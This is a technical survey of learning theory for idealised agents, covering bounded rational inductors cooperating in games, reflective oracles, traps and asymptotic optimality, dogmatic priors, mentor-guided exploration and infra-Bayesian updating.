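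A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) doesn't have to avoid regret, so it doesn't have to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of play that gives each player more than its maximin value, there are two BRIAs whose frequencies of play converge to a pattern as close to it as one likes. Conversely, a BRIA whose hypotheses include the simplest fixed rules must average at least its maximin value in the limit, because one option guarantees that much.

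The proof constructs the two agents together. For the prisoner's dilemma, let both agents always estimate 0.5 and follow a shared random schedule:

| Share of rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent that runs tests | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | cooperates | cooperates | neither | 2/3, 2/3 |
| 2.5% | cooperates | defects | agent 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2.5% | defects | defects | agent 1 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2.5% | defects | cooperates | agent 2 | 1, 0 |
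| 2.5% | defects | defects | agent 2 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The agents earn 0.6 per round from mutual cooperation alone and about 0.64 in total. Their estimates are only 0.5, so they don't overestimate.

The agents must also cover every hypothesis that infinitely often promises more than 0.5. When agent 1 runs tests, it tests all such hypotheses that recommend the option it is taking, and agent 2 defects. Agent 1 therefore gets at most 1/3, so each test lowers a hypothesis's record by more than 1/6. The schedule does not depend on what the hypotheses promise, so each one is tested infinitely many times, and every record goes to minus infinity. For example, "Defect, and expect 1" gets a bad record because the agent tests it only when the other agent also defects.

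The hypotheses must be unable to predict the schedule. Otherwise one of them could promise a reward of 1 for defecting in the cooperative rounds and 0 in all others. Tests in the other rounds could never lower its record, so the agent would have to try defecting while the other cooperated, and would find the promise true. Oesterheld and colleagues use true randomness for simplicity but note that pseudorandom numbers would do, provided the hypotheses can't predict them.

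The 10% can be any positive share, but this construction keeps it fixed. If the chance of a test in round t shrank like 1/t, a hypothesis that outpromised the agent only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would almost certainly be tested only finitely many times, and the agent would not cover it.

### How it differs from the theorem for repeated games

Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a theorem about repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it. In the older theorem, players care about later rounds. A player that defects gains 1/3 today but loses more later, when the other player punishes it, so a patient player prefers to cooperate.

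BRIAs are myopic, and the punishments in the table don't respond to anything. If agent 1 defected in one of the cooperative rounds, it would get 1 instead of 2/3, and agent 2 would carry on as before. Agent 1 cooperates because it has received 1/3 every time it tested defecting. For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues describe their theorem as unrelated to the one for repeated games. They see BRIAs as a promising model of "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike should cooperate even in a single round.

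The theorem identifies the outcomes that some pair of BRIAs can reach, but it doesn't determine which one a given pair will reach. The agents in the table share a schedule designed for them. To see what agents without such a schedule might do, suppose both players run the same deterministic auction, with the same hypotheses in the same order. The game is symmetric, so they make the same choice and get the same reward in every round. Cooperating therefore always gives each player 2/3, and defecting always gives each 1/3. A BRIA must get at least as much reward as an option guarantees, so both learn to cooperate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

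If the players list their hypotheses in different orders, they will test them in different rounds. An agent that tests the hypothesis "defect, and expect 1" while the other player cooperates gets the full reward of 1. The hypothesis earns back whatever it bid, so it can keep outbidding its rivals as long as the other player cooperates. Whether two auction-based agents cooperate therefore depends on details that the criterion does not specify, such as the order of their hypotheses.

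Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether the frequencies of BRIAs' choices converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. These frequencies don't always do so, because BRIAs can cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation there is neither kind of equilibrium.

### Is the result too permissive?

The theorem also allows some very unequal outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, one agent could cooperate in nearly every round while the other defected in about 40% of them. The first would average a reward of about 0.4 and the second about 0.8, and both would satisfy the criterion.

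Matching pennies is a more extreme case. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A player who always shows the same side may lose every round, so the maximin value is 0, and the theorem allows a pair of BRIAs in which one wins about 90% of the rounds. The other could estimate its reward at 0.05, for example. Whenever it tested a more ambitious hypothesis, its opponent would predict which side it would show and win. A learner with low regret, which can randomise, would win at least half of the rounds in the long run.

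In the criterion's defence, an agent without private randomness can't be sure of more than its maximin value against an opponent that foresees every choice. But the agents in the proof also reject hypotheses that are right most of the time. The criterion allows this because the evidence it requires against a hypothesis doesn't have to be representative. For example, "Cooperate, and expect 2/3" is exactly right in 90% of the rounds in the table, but the agent tests it only when the other agent defects, so its record falls by 2/3 with every test.

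A stricter criterion could require tests to be representative of all the rounds in which a hypothesis outpromises the agent. The agents in the table would then have to test defection in cooperative rounds too, and would learn that it earns more reward. This would rule out their cooperation along with the unequal outcomes. It would not rule out cooperation between two copies of the same auction, because a copy defects in exactly the rounds in which the agent tests defection. The case for cooperation between similar agents therefore doesn't depend on selective testing, and is stronger than the general theorem suggests.

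### Beliefs with a grain of truth

A Bayesian player starts with beliefs about the other players' strategies and usually takes later rounds into account as well as the present one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games. If each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a grain of truth. The equilibrium is for the whole repeated game, so it may include cooperation backed by threats.

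The condition is hard to meet because a Bayesian player's strategy depends on its beliefs. Suppose both players consider the same class of strategies. Each player's best response to its beliefs may lie outside that class, and then the other player gives it zero probability. Adding the missing strategy to the class changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may also be outside the class.

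Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any belief about which member of the class the opponent is using. One example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A patient player who is sure that the other will start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But this class is far too small to represent real uncertainty about an opponent. The class of all computable strategies is large enough, but the best response to a mixture of them is not always computable.

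John Nachbar proved that for many games, including matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four natural conditions at once. First, the players must be able to learn to predict each other. Second, the class must contain simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the options renamed. Third, it must always contain a nearly best response. Fourth, for every strategy that randomises, it must contain a deterministic one that takes only options that the randomising strategy chooses with more than some minimum probability.

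### Reflective oracles

If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and neither ever finishes. They can avoid this by consulting a reflective oracle instead. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T gives output A on this input greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the answer may be random. If T may run forever without giving an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs in some consistent way.

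The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting A is greater than 1/2, then output B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes or always answered no would be wrong. An oracle that answers by tossing a fair coin makes that probability exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can be consistent in this way about all programs at once.

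*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles to define a class containing every strategy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can follow. The class includes all computable strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues show that it also includes the best responses of Bayesian players who consider the whole class possible. Choosing a best response is hard when two options may be equally good, because no amount of calculation can confirm that two values are exactly equal. The player instead asks the oracle which option is better and follows the answer, which may be random if there is a tie. Nachbar's result does not apply to this class because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it.

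According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper focused on games whose rules the players don't know, and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give that proof for repeated games with known rewards. For every ε > 0, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds eventually choose heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player never has a reason to randomise, and it happens only because both options become exactly equal in value and the oracle breaks the tie.

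If the players don't know the game, Bayesian reasoning alone is not enough, because a player may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous and never find out. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. In any computable game, if all players do this, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. The players need not know at the start that other players exist.

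These strategies are "limit-computable", which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there is no general way to know how close each guess is. The players must also share a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real players, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

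An ordinary Bayesian player treats its own choice as independent of the other player's simultaneous choice, so it defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives agents beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour. Such an "embedded" agent learns from its own choices as well as its observations. If it thinks the other player may be a copy of itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate.

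They work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the rewards in the table at the start of this section, multiplied by three. Both players care only about the present round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise expects the other's policy to be drawn at random from a large class. If the other is a copy, both players make the same choice, so cooperating earns each a reward of 2/3 instead of 1/3. If the other is not a copy, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1/3. Each player therefore cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

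Suppose the players really are identical and have defected in every round so far. A copy was certain to match the agent's moves. Let m be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have done so. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other player is a copy is now

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose that α = 0.1, that 5% of policies would always defect against a defector, and that half of the remaining ones stop defecting with each round. After one, two, three and four rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy rises from 10% to about 17%, 28%, 40% and 50.4%. Both players then cooperate from round 5 on. If 20% of policies would always defect, the probability could never rise above about 36%, and the players would defect forever.

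A stranger could imitate the agent for a while and then defect, but it could exploit the agent only once, because a copy would never make a different move from the agent's after the same history.

The outcome depends on α, which is part of the agent's initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The argument is weaker when the other player is clearly a different program. If an agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are independent, it behaves in the long run like an ordinary Bayesian player, and play again approaches a Nash equilibrium.

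More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that if embedded agents have a grain of truth in a repeated game, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, and what it observes never contradicts those beliefs. In a correlated equilibrium, a player considering disobeying its signal assumes that the others will still obey theirs, whereas an embedded agent may believe that if it acted differently, similar agents would too.

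To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that considers all computable universes as well as universes whose agents use the predictor itself. As with reflective oracles, no program can compute it and all agents must share it. They expect that any practical approximation would probably lose the grain of truth, and leave open how much of the cooperation would remain.

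When agents don't know their reward functions, any set of deterministic policies in any game can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its present policy would be disastrous, so it never departs and never discovers its mistake. The coverage requirement keeps a BRIA from getting stuck in this way. Thompson sampling would also make a Bayesian agent explore, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that random exploration can leave an agent permanently unable to act.

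## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that aims only at the present reward can permanently reduce its future rewards. Suppose an agent runs a fishing boat and chooses a small or a large catch in each round. The fish stock starts at 1, and the agent can see how large it is. A small catch gives a reward of half the stock, which then recovers. A large catch gives a reward of 0.8 times the stock but permanently halves the stock. Always taking small catches gives 0.5 per round forever. Ten large catches in a row give about 1.6 in total and leave a stock of less than 0.001.

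An agent that meets the criterion for a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) must ruin this fishery. The hypothesis "take the large catch, and expect 0.8 of the stock" is always accurate, so from some round on the agent must estimate at least that much. If it took only finitely many large catches, the stock would settle at some amount s. The agent would then estimate at least 0.8s in every later round but earn only 0.5s, and the criterion forbids such persistent overestimation. It must therefore take large catches infinitely often, and its average reward tends to zero.

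### Two doors

An agent that cares about later rewards has to learn where its actions lead, and it may learn this only after making a mistake it cannot undo. Suppose the agent must open one of two doors in the first round and can never go back. Every later reward is 1 behind the left door and 0 behind the right door. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped.

The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before it chooses. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected average reward is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. Its expected average reward is therefore at most 1/2 in at least one of them, although the correct door would give 1. For the same reason, the agent cannot guarantee low policy regret in the environment that permanently punishes a first move.

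A trap is a state from which good rewards are out of reach, like the room behind the bad door. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that, because of traps, no learner can guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even if it has a finite list of environments that includes the true one.

### Optimal from here on

A weaker goal is to do as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of it. Let γ_t be the weight the agent gives to the reward of round t, and let Γ_t be the sum of the weights from round t onwards. The value of a policy in round t, given the history so far, is

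V_t = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + …],

which is a weighted average of future rewards. Under geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than about 460 rounds ahead have less than 1% of the weight, so the agent has an effective horizon of a few hundred rounds.

Let V*_t be the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if the gap V*_t − V_t tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n rounds tends to zero as n grows, which allows serious mistakes to continue if they become rare enough.

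Both definitions compare the agent only with policies that start from its current position. Once the agent is behind the bad door, every policy has a value of 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think it is unavoidable for learners in environments with traps.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, studied a Bayesian agent with a finite or countable list of environments that includes the true one. The agent gives each environment a positive prior probability and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. Hutter proved that if a single policy approaches the optimal average reward in every environment on the list, the agent's policy does too.

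The theorem holds because the Bayesian policy has the highest possible average reward under the prior, and therefore the smallest average shortfall. Suppose some rival falls at most 0.001 short of the optimum in every environment, and the true environment has a prior probability of 0.02. The rival's average shortfall is at most 0.001, so the Bayesian agent's is too. The Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by 0.02, is then at most 0.001, so that shortfall is at most 0.05. The theorem gives no useful bound for the two doors, because no rival succeeds in both environments.

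It does apply to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and the process is ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every state. A simple rival agent acts at random for the first m^(2/3) of m rounds and then follows the policy that looks best. Over a million rounds it explores for 10,000, which lowers its average reward by at most 0.01, and the errors in its estimates are also on the order of 0.01. Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards, but for these processes that version requires the agent's effective horizon to grow without limit, which doesn't happen under geometric discounting.

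*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) replaces ergodicity with two conditions on rewards alone. An environment is recoverable if the agent can still achieve the best long-run average reward after any finite series of actions. It is value-stable if, after k bad actions, the agent can also catch up with one that has always acted optimally, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k.

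A ladder on which only the bottom rung gives a reward is an environment that is recoverable but not value-stable. An agent that has climbed one rung per round for a thousand rounds needs another thousand to climb back down. The environment would be value-stable if the agent could jump to the bottom in a single round.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that, for any countable list of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best average reward in all of them. If the environments are only recoverable, the guarantee is weaker. The agent's average reward comes close to the best one infinitely often, but it may drop in between.

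Slow recovery is a problem because it makes the agent lose too much reward when it searches. Suppose option a gives a reward of 1/2 and option b gives nothing. In another environment, b starts to give a reward of 1 once the agent has taken b more times in a row than it has ever taken a. After 1,000 rounds of a, the agent needs 1,001 rounds of b to check, and if it finds nothing, its average reward has fallen to about 0.25. In further environments on the list, the reward of 1 becomes available only after the agent has taken a at least s times, for larger and larger s. The agent must therefore repeat the search forever or risk missing the reward.

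If the environments are not recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter can still guarantee the average reward that remains achievable after the worst possible start, provided the agent can return to that level quickly. In the two-door example, this average is 0, and it would be 0.3 if the bad room gave a reward of 0.3.

### Every computable environment

Lattimore and Hutter dropped all such conditions and considered every deterministic environment that a program can compute. For computable discount weights, they proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class.

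Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and γ = 0.99. At the start of a run of 28 downs, the agent's value is at most about 0.38 instead of 0.5, so a strongly optimal agent makes only finitely many such runs. A second environment is identical until the agent has made its last such run. After that, 28 downs in a row make every further down give a reward of 1. Going down until this reward starts, and then continuing, has a value of about 0.75, but the agent never makes 28 downs in a row again, so its value stays at 0.5.

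No deterministic program can be weakly asymptotically optimal either, because an environment can run the program and reward only the actions it doesn't take. With some discount weights, even an uncomputable policy can't achieve it. If γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the weight remaining at round t falls on rounds from 2t onwards. The agent may then have to explore for t rounds to find a hidden reward, and doing this repeatedly would lose too much reward.

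Under geometric discounting, however, a weakly optimal policy exists. The agent keeps a list of all the environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its history. In each round t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t rounds. By round one million, a burst lasts about 14 rounds, and the agent has spent only about 100 rounds exploring. Because the bursts never stop and keep getting longer, any fixed sequence of actions that would expose an error in the agent's model eventually comes up by chance. This policy is not computable, because no program can always find the first environment that agrees with the agent's history.

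*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows environments that involve chance. The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new environment from its beliefs after each effective horizon. If the true environment is on a countable list and has a positive prior probability, the expected gap V*_t − V_t tends to zero. The chance of a serious shortfall in round t therefore also tends to zero, though the proof gives no rate. The proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds also relies on a recoverability condition and mild conditions on the discount weights.

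Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then found a policy that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided the agent's horizon is bounded. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Lattimore and Hutter's argument doesn't apply to Inq because it decides at random whether to explore. A deterministic agent's value drops whenever it is about to explore, but Inq's value hardly changes when its probability of exploring is tiny. That probability can tend to zero slowly enough for Inq to keep exploring forever.

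### When a Bayesian agent stops exploring

AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the 1s never starting, and assigns earlier starting rounds a higher probability than later ones.

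Suppose the agent tries the second action in round 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns probability 102/103 to the 1s never coming. With γ = 0.9, one more try has a value of at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 it gets by not trying. The agent never tries the second action again, and if the 1s were going to start in round 101, it loses 1/2 per round from then on. Its decision was reasonable given its beliefs, but those beliefs depended heavily on the prior.

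*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a prior can do. Let the dogma be any computable policy, such as "always take the option with reward 0.1". Let ξ be AIXI's usual mixture of all computable environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the dogma, and that gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The "dogmatic prior" gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, so every computable environment still has a positive probability.

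While the agent obeys, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience would be disastrous. Disobeying therefore has a value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from obeying, it obeys, even if another option would give a reward of 1 in every round. It never gets the evidence that would correct its belief, much like the inductor-based agent that always takes the five-dollar bill.

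This threat does not affect a myopic agent, because such an agent gives no weight to later punishment. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a horizon of one round does learn to predict sequences.

They also show that these priors undermine two standards by which AIXI was considered optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but so does every other policy when the class contains all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, the class includes an environment where future rewards depend on the action taken when the two first disagree. An agent that takes the policy's action gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and an agent that takes the rival's action gets 0. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

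The other standard, Legg–Hutter intelligence, is a policy's expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score under its own prior. Under a different universal prior, AIXI can score close to 0 while the best possible score is close to 1, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural" that would exclude them. A dogmatic prior corresponds to a programming language in which some programs are unusually short. We could require that short programs translate between this language and a reference language, but we would then have to decide which reference language is natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the theorem for classes of environments that need not contain the Bayesian mixture.

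### Why exploring everything is fatal

An agent that never stops exploring avoids dogma but puts itself in danger. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world normally has many ways to destroy itself.

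An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation in which some fixed, computable k-round course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε. The theorem also requires the "No Heaven Assumption", that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't repeatedly come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

The first step of the proof is to show that the agent tries everything. Suppose it jumped off a ledge only finitely many times, say 20, although it kept coming back to the ledge. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the 21st jump and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well. To be strongly optimal in the second, it would have to jump again, because not jumping leaves its value well below 1. So an agent that is strongly optimal in every computable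 environment must jump infinitely often. If each jump destroys it with probability at least 0.01, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%, and its chance of surviving all of them is zero.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because the dangerous situation must keep coming up in a positive share of all rounds. Thompson sampling and Inq both try everything, even in environments that violate the No Heaven Assumption.

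This result depends on how seriously the agent must take strange possibilities. One member of the team wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and never tested it. He gave up a possible benefit forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do. An agent that treats the 21st jump as hopeless can survive, but it has no guarantee for the environment in which that jump would have been rewarded.

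A BRIA is in the same position. Suppose it can always open a red door, after which every reward is zero. Unless the agent's average reward tends to 1, it must at some point test the hypothesis "open the red door, and expect a reward of 1". It still satisfies the criterion after opening the door if its estimates fall towards zero.

All these models describe destruction only indirectly. The agent's program keeps running and choosing actions after the disaster, even if those actions no longer have any effect. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, criticise AIXI for assuming that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They study a version, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions and observations together, as products of the same laws. With this change, some sequences of actions can prevent the predictor from learning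 even a pattern as simple as each observation repeating the agent's last action. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes this for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful sequences, and they consider reflective oracles a better foundation.

### What the remedies cost

Most reinforcement learning theory excludes traps, either by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake or by dividing learning into episodes that each start afresh. Kosoy observes that the second approach makes sense only if many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The 2026 condition that past choices have a total effect of at most order √T also excludes traps. Cohen and colleagues warn that such assumptions differ from ordinary simplifications. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often does only slightly worse, but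 one designed for an environment without traps may fail completely when it meets one.

An agent can instead accept its prior and act on it, as AIXI does. It will then avoid actions it considers too dangerous, and nobody has shown that an agent can do better in general without outside help. But its safety and success both depend on the prior. If the prior favours the wrong door, the agent opens it, and if the prior is dogmatic, the agent never leaves a poor routine.

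Kosoy's solution, delegative reinforcement learning, gives the agent an adviser. The agent can let the adviser make a decision and watch what the adviser does. In the example with two doors, delegating once is enough if the adviser knows which door is bad. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this setting when the environment is one of finitely many Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. The proof does not assume that the environment is free of traps.

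According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the adviser take it there, and the adviser must always have some chance of picking the best action. If the adviser never picks it, the agent never learns it. The chance can be small, but then the agent has to ask often. If the chance is 1%, the agent needs about 100 questions on average to see the best action once in a single state.

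This method doesn't carry over to general environments, where the agent may never be in the same state twice. For these, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act. The more Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can't keep learning substantial amounts forever, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. This holds in every computable environment if the horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers.

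Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where some squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq and Thompson sampling, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of the rounds.

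The guarantee is much weaker than optimality, since a poor mentor sets a low standard. It also doesn't make Mentee safe, because Mentee follows its own beliefs when it acts on its own, and a mistaken belief can still lead it into a trap. If a mentor could recognise every dangerous action in advance, it would be better to let the agent act and have the mentor veto those actions. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for cases where the mentor can't do this. A mentor might never take a complicated and disastrous series of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else begins it.

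## What can be guaranteed when none of the agent's hypotheses is true?

The guarantees for Thompson sampling and other Bayesian agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which learning theorists call realizability. When this assumption fails, more data may make a Bayesian agent more confident without making its choices better.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose an agent chooses between options a and b, each of which pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent considers two hypotheses about these probabilities, and both are false.

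| | a pays 1 | b pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the agent takes a 50 times and gets 20 ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by about 100,000. If it takes b 50 times and gets 30 ones, the odds still move towards the first hypothesis, by a factor of about 3. So whatever mixture of options the agent takes, it becomes practically certain of the first hypothesis, and from some round on it always takes a. It then loses 0.2 per round forever, and neither exploration nor Thompson sampling would help.

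The agent keeps expecting 0.6 and receiving 0.4. Bayes' rule does not correct this gap because it only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the second hypothesis predicts the rewards even worse. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) could not behave like this, since its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.

An agent could try to avoid the problem by considering more hypotheses, but it can't consider everything. "No free lunch" theorems imply that an agent can't treat all environments as equally possible and still learn (Gelb, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, 2025). A learner also can't run a perfect description of an environment that takes more computation than the learner has (Diffractor, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, 2020). This limits an agent that is part of its environment, because the real world contains the agent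 itself and may contain other agents that are more complex. Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every computable environment, has no hypothesis for a world that contains it, because the predictor is not computable.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Diffractor is the pen name of Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy. Their approach allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. For example, a hypothesis about a sequence of bits might be that every other bit is 0, with the rest left open. Such a hypothesis can be true even if no program the agent could run predicts the whole sequence.

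Formally, a hypothesis H assigns each option a a set H(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment may use any distribution in the set, and it may change its choice from round to round in response to the agent's past behaviour. The agent cannot say how likely each distribution is, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. It values the option at the lowest expected reward in the set,

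V(a) = min E_μ[r], taken over all μ in H(a),

and takes the option with the highest value.

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the hypothesis allows two distributions, one that gives red a probability of 0.3 and one that gives it 0.7. The agent can take a sure 0.45 or a bet that pays 1 if the ball drawn is red.

| | Red has probability 0.3 | Red has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
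| Bet on red | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sure amount | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The agent takes the sure amount. A Bayesian who thought the two distributions equally likely would value the bet at 0.5 and take it. Adding mixtures of the two distributions to the set changes nothing, because a mixture is never worse than the worse of the two.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) connects this rule with the Ellsberg paradox. People usually pay less for a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of colours than for a bet on one that is half red and half black, whichever colour they bet on. No prior explains this, because a Bayesian's values for the bets on red and black must add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.5. With the set in the example, both bets are worth 0.3. Randomising can also be strictly better than any fixed choice. An agent that picks its colour with a fair coin wins with probability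 0.5 whatever the urn contains, provided the ball doesn't depend on the coin.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent that reasons about worst cases can't simply apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set and then look for the new worst case. Diffractor shows why with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first, it gets 1 if it names the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

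Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is best, since it helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second. The agent must also plan what to say if it sees heads. Saying "heads" would earn 1 on average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" would earn 0.5 and 0.75. Saying "tails" is the better plan because its worst case is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

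Now suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent ignores the case where the coin shows tails, then depending on the environment, either "heads" gives a reward of 1 and "tails" gives 0, or the reverse. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update solves this by carrying forward the value of the branch that didn't happen. The agent's plan for tails contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The agent adds these amounts to what it can still get, which it weights by the probability of seeing heads:

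| | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + ½ · 1 = 1 | 0.25 + ½ · 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + ½ · 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The ranking is the same as before the coin landed. In general, the agent stores each distribution with a weight and an offset. After an observation, it removes the outcomes that are now impossible, adds their expected reward to the offset, and rescales the results. If every set contains a single distribution, this update is the same as Bayes' rule.

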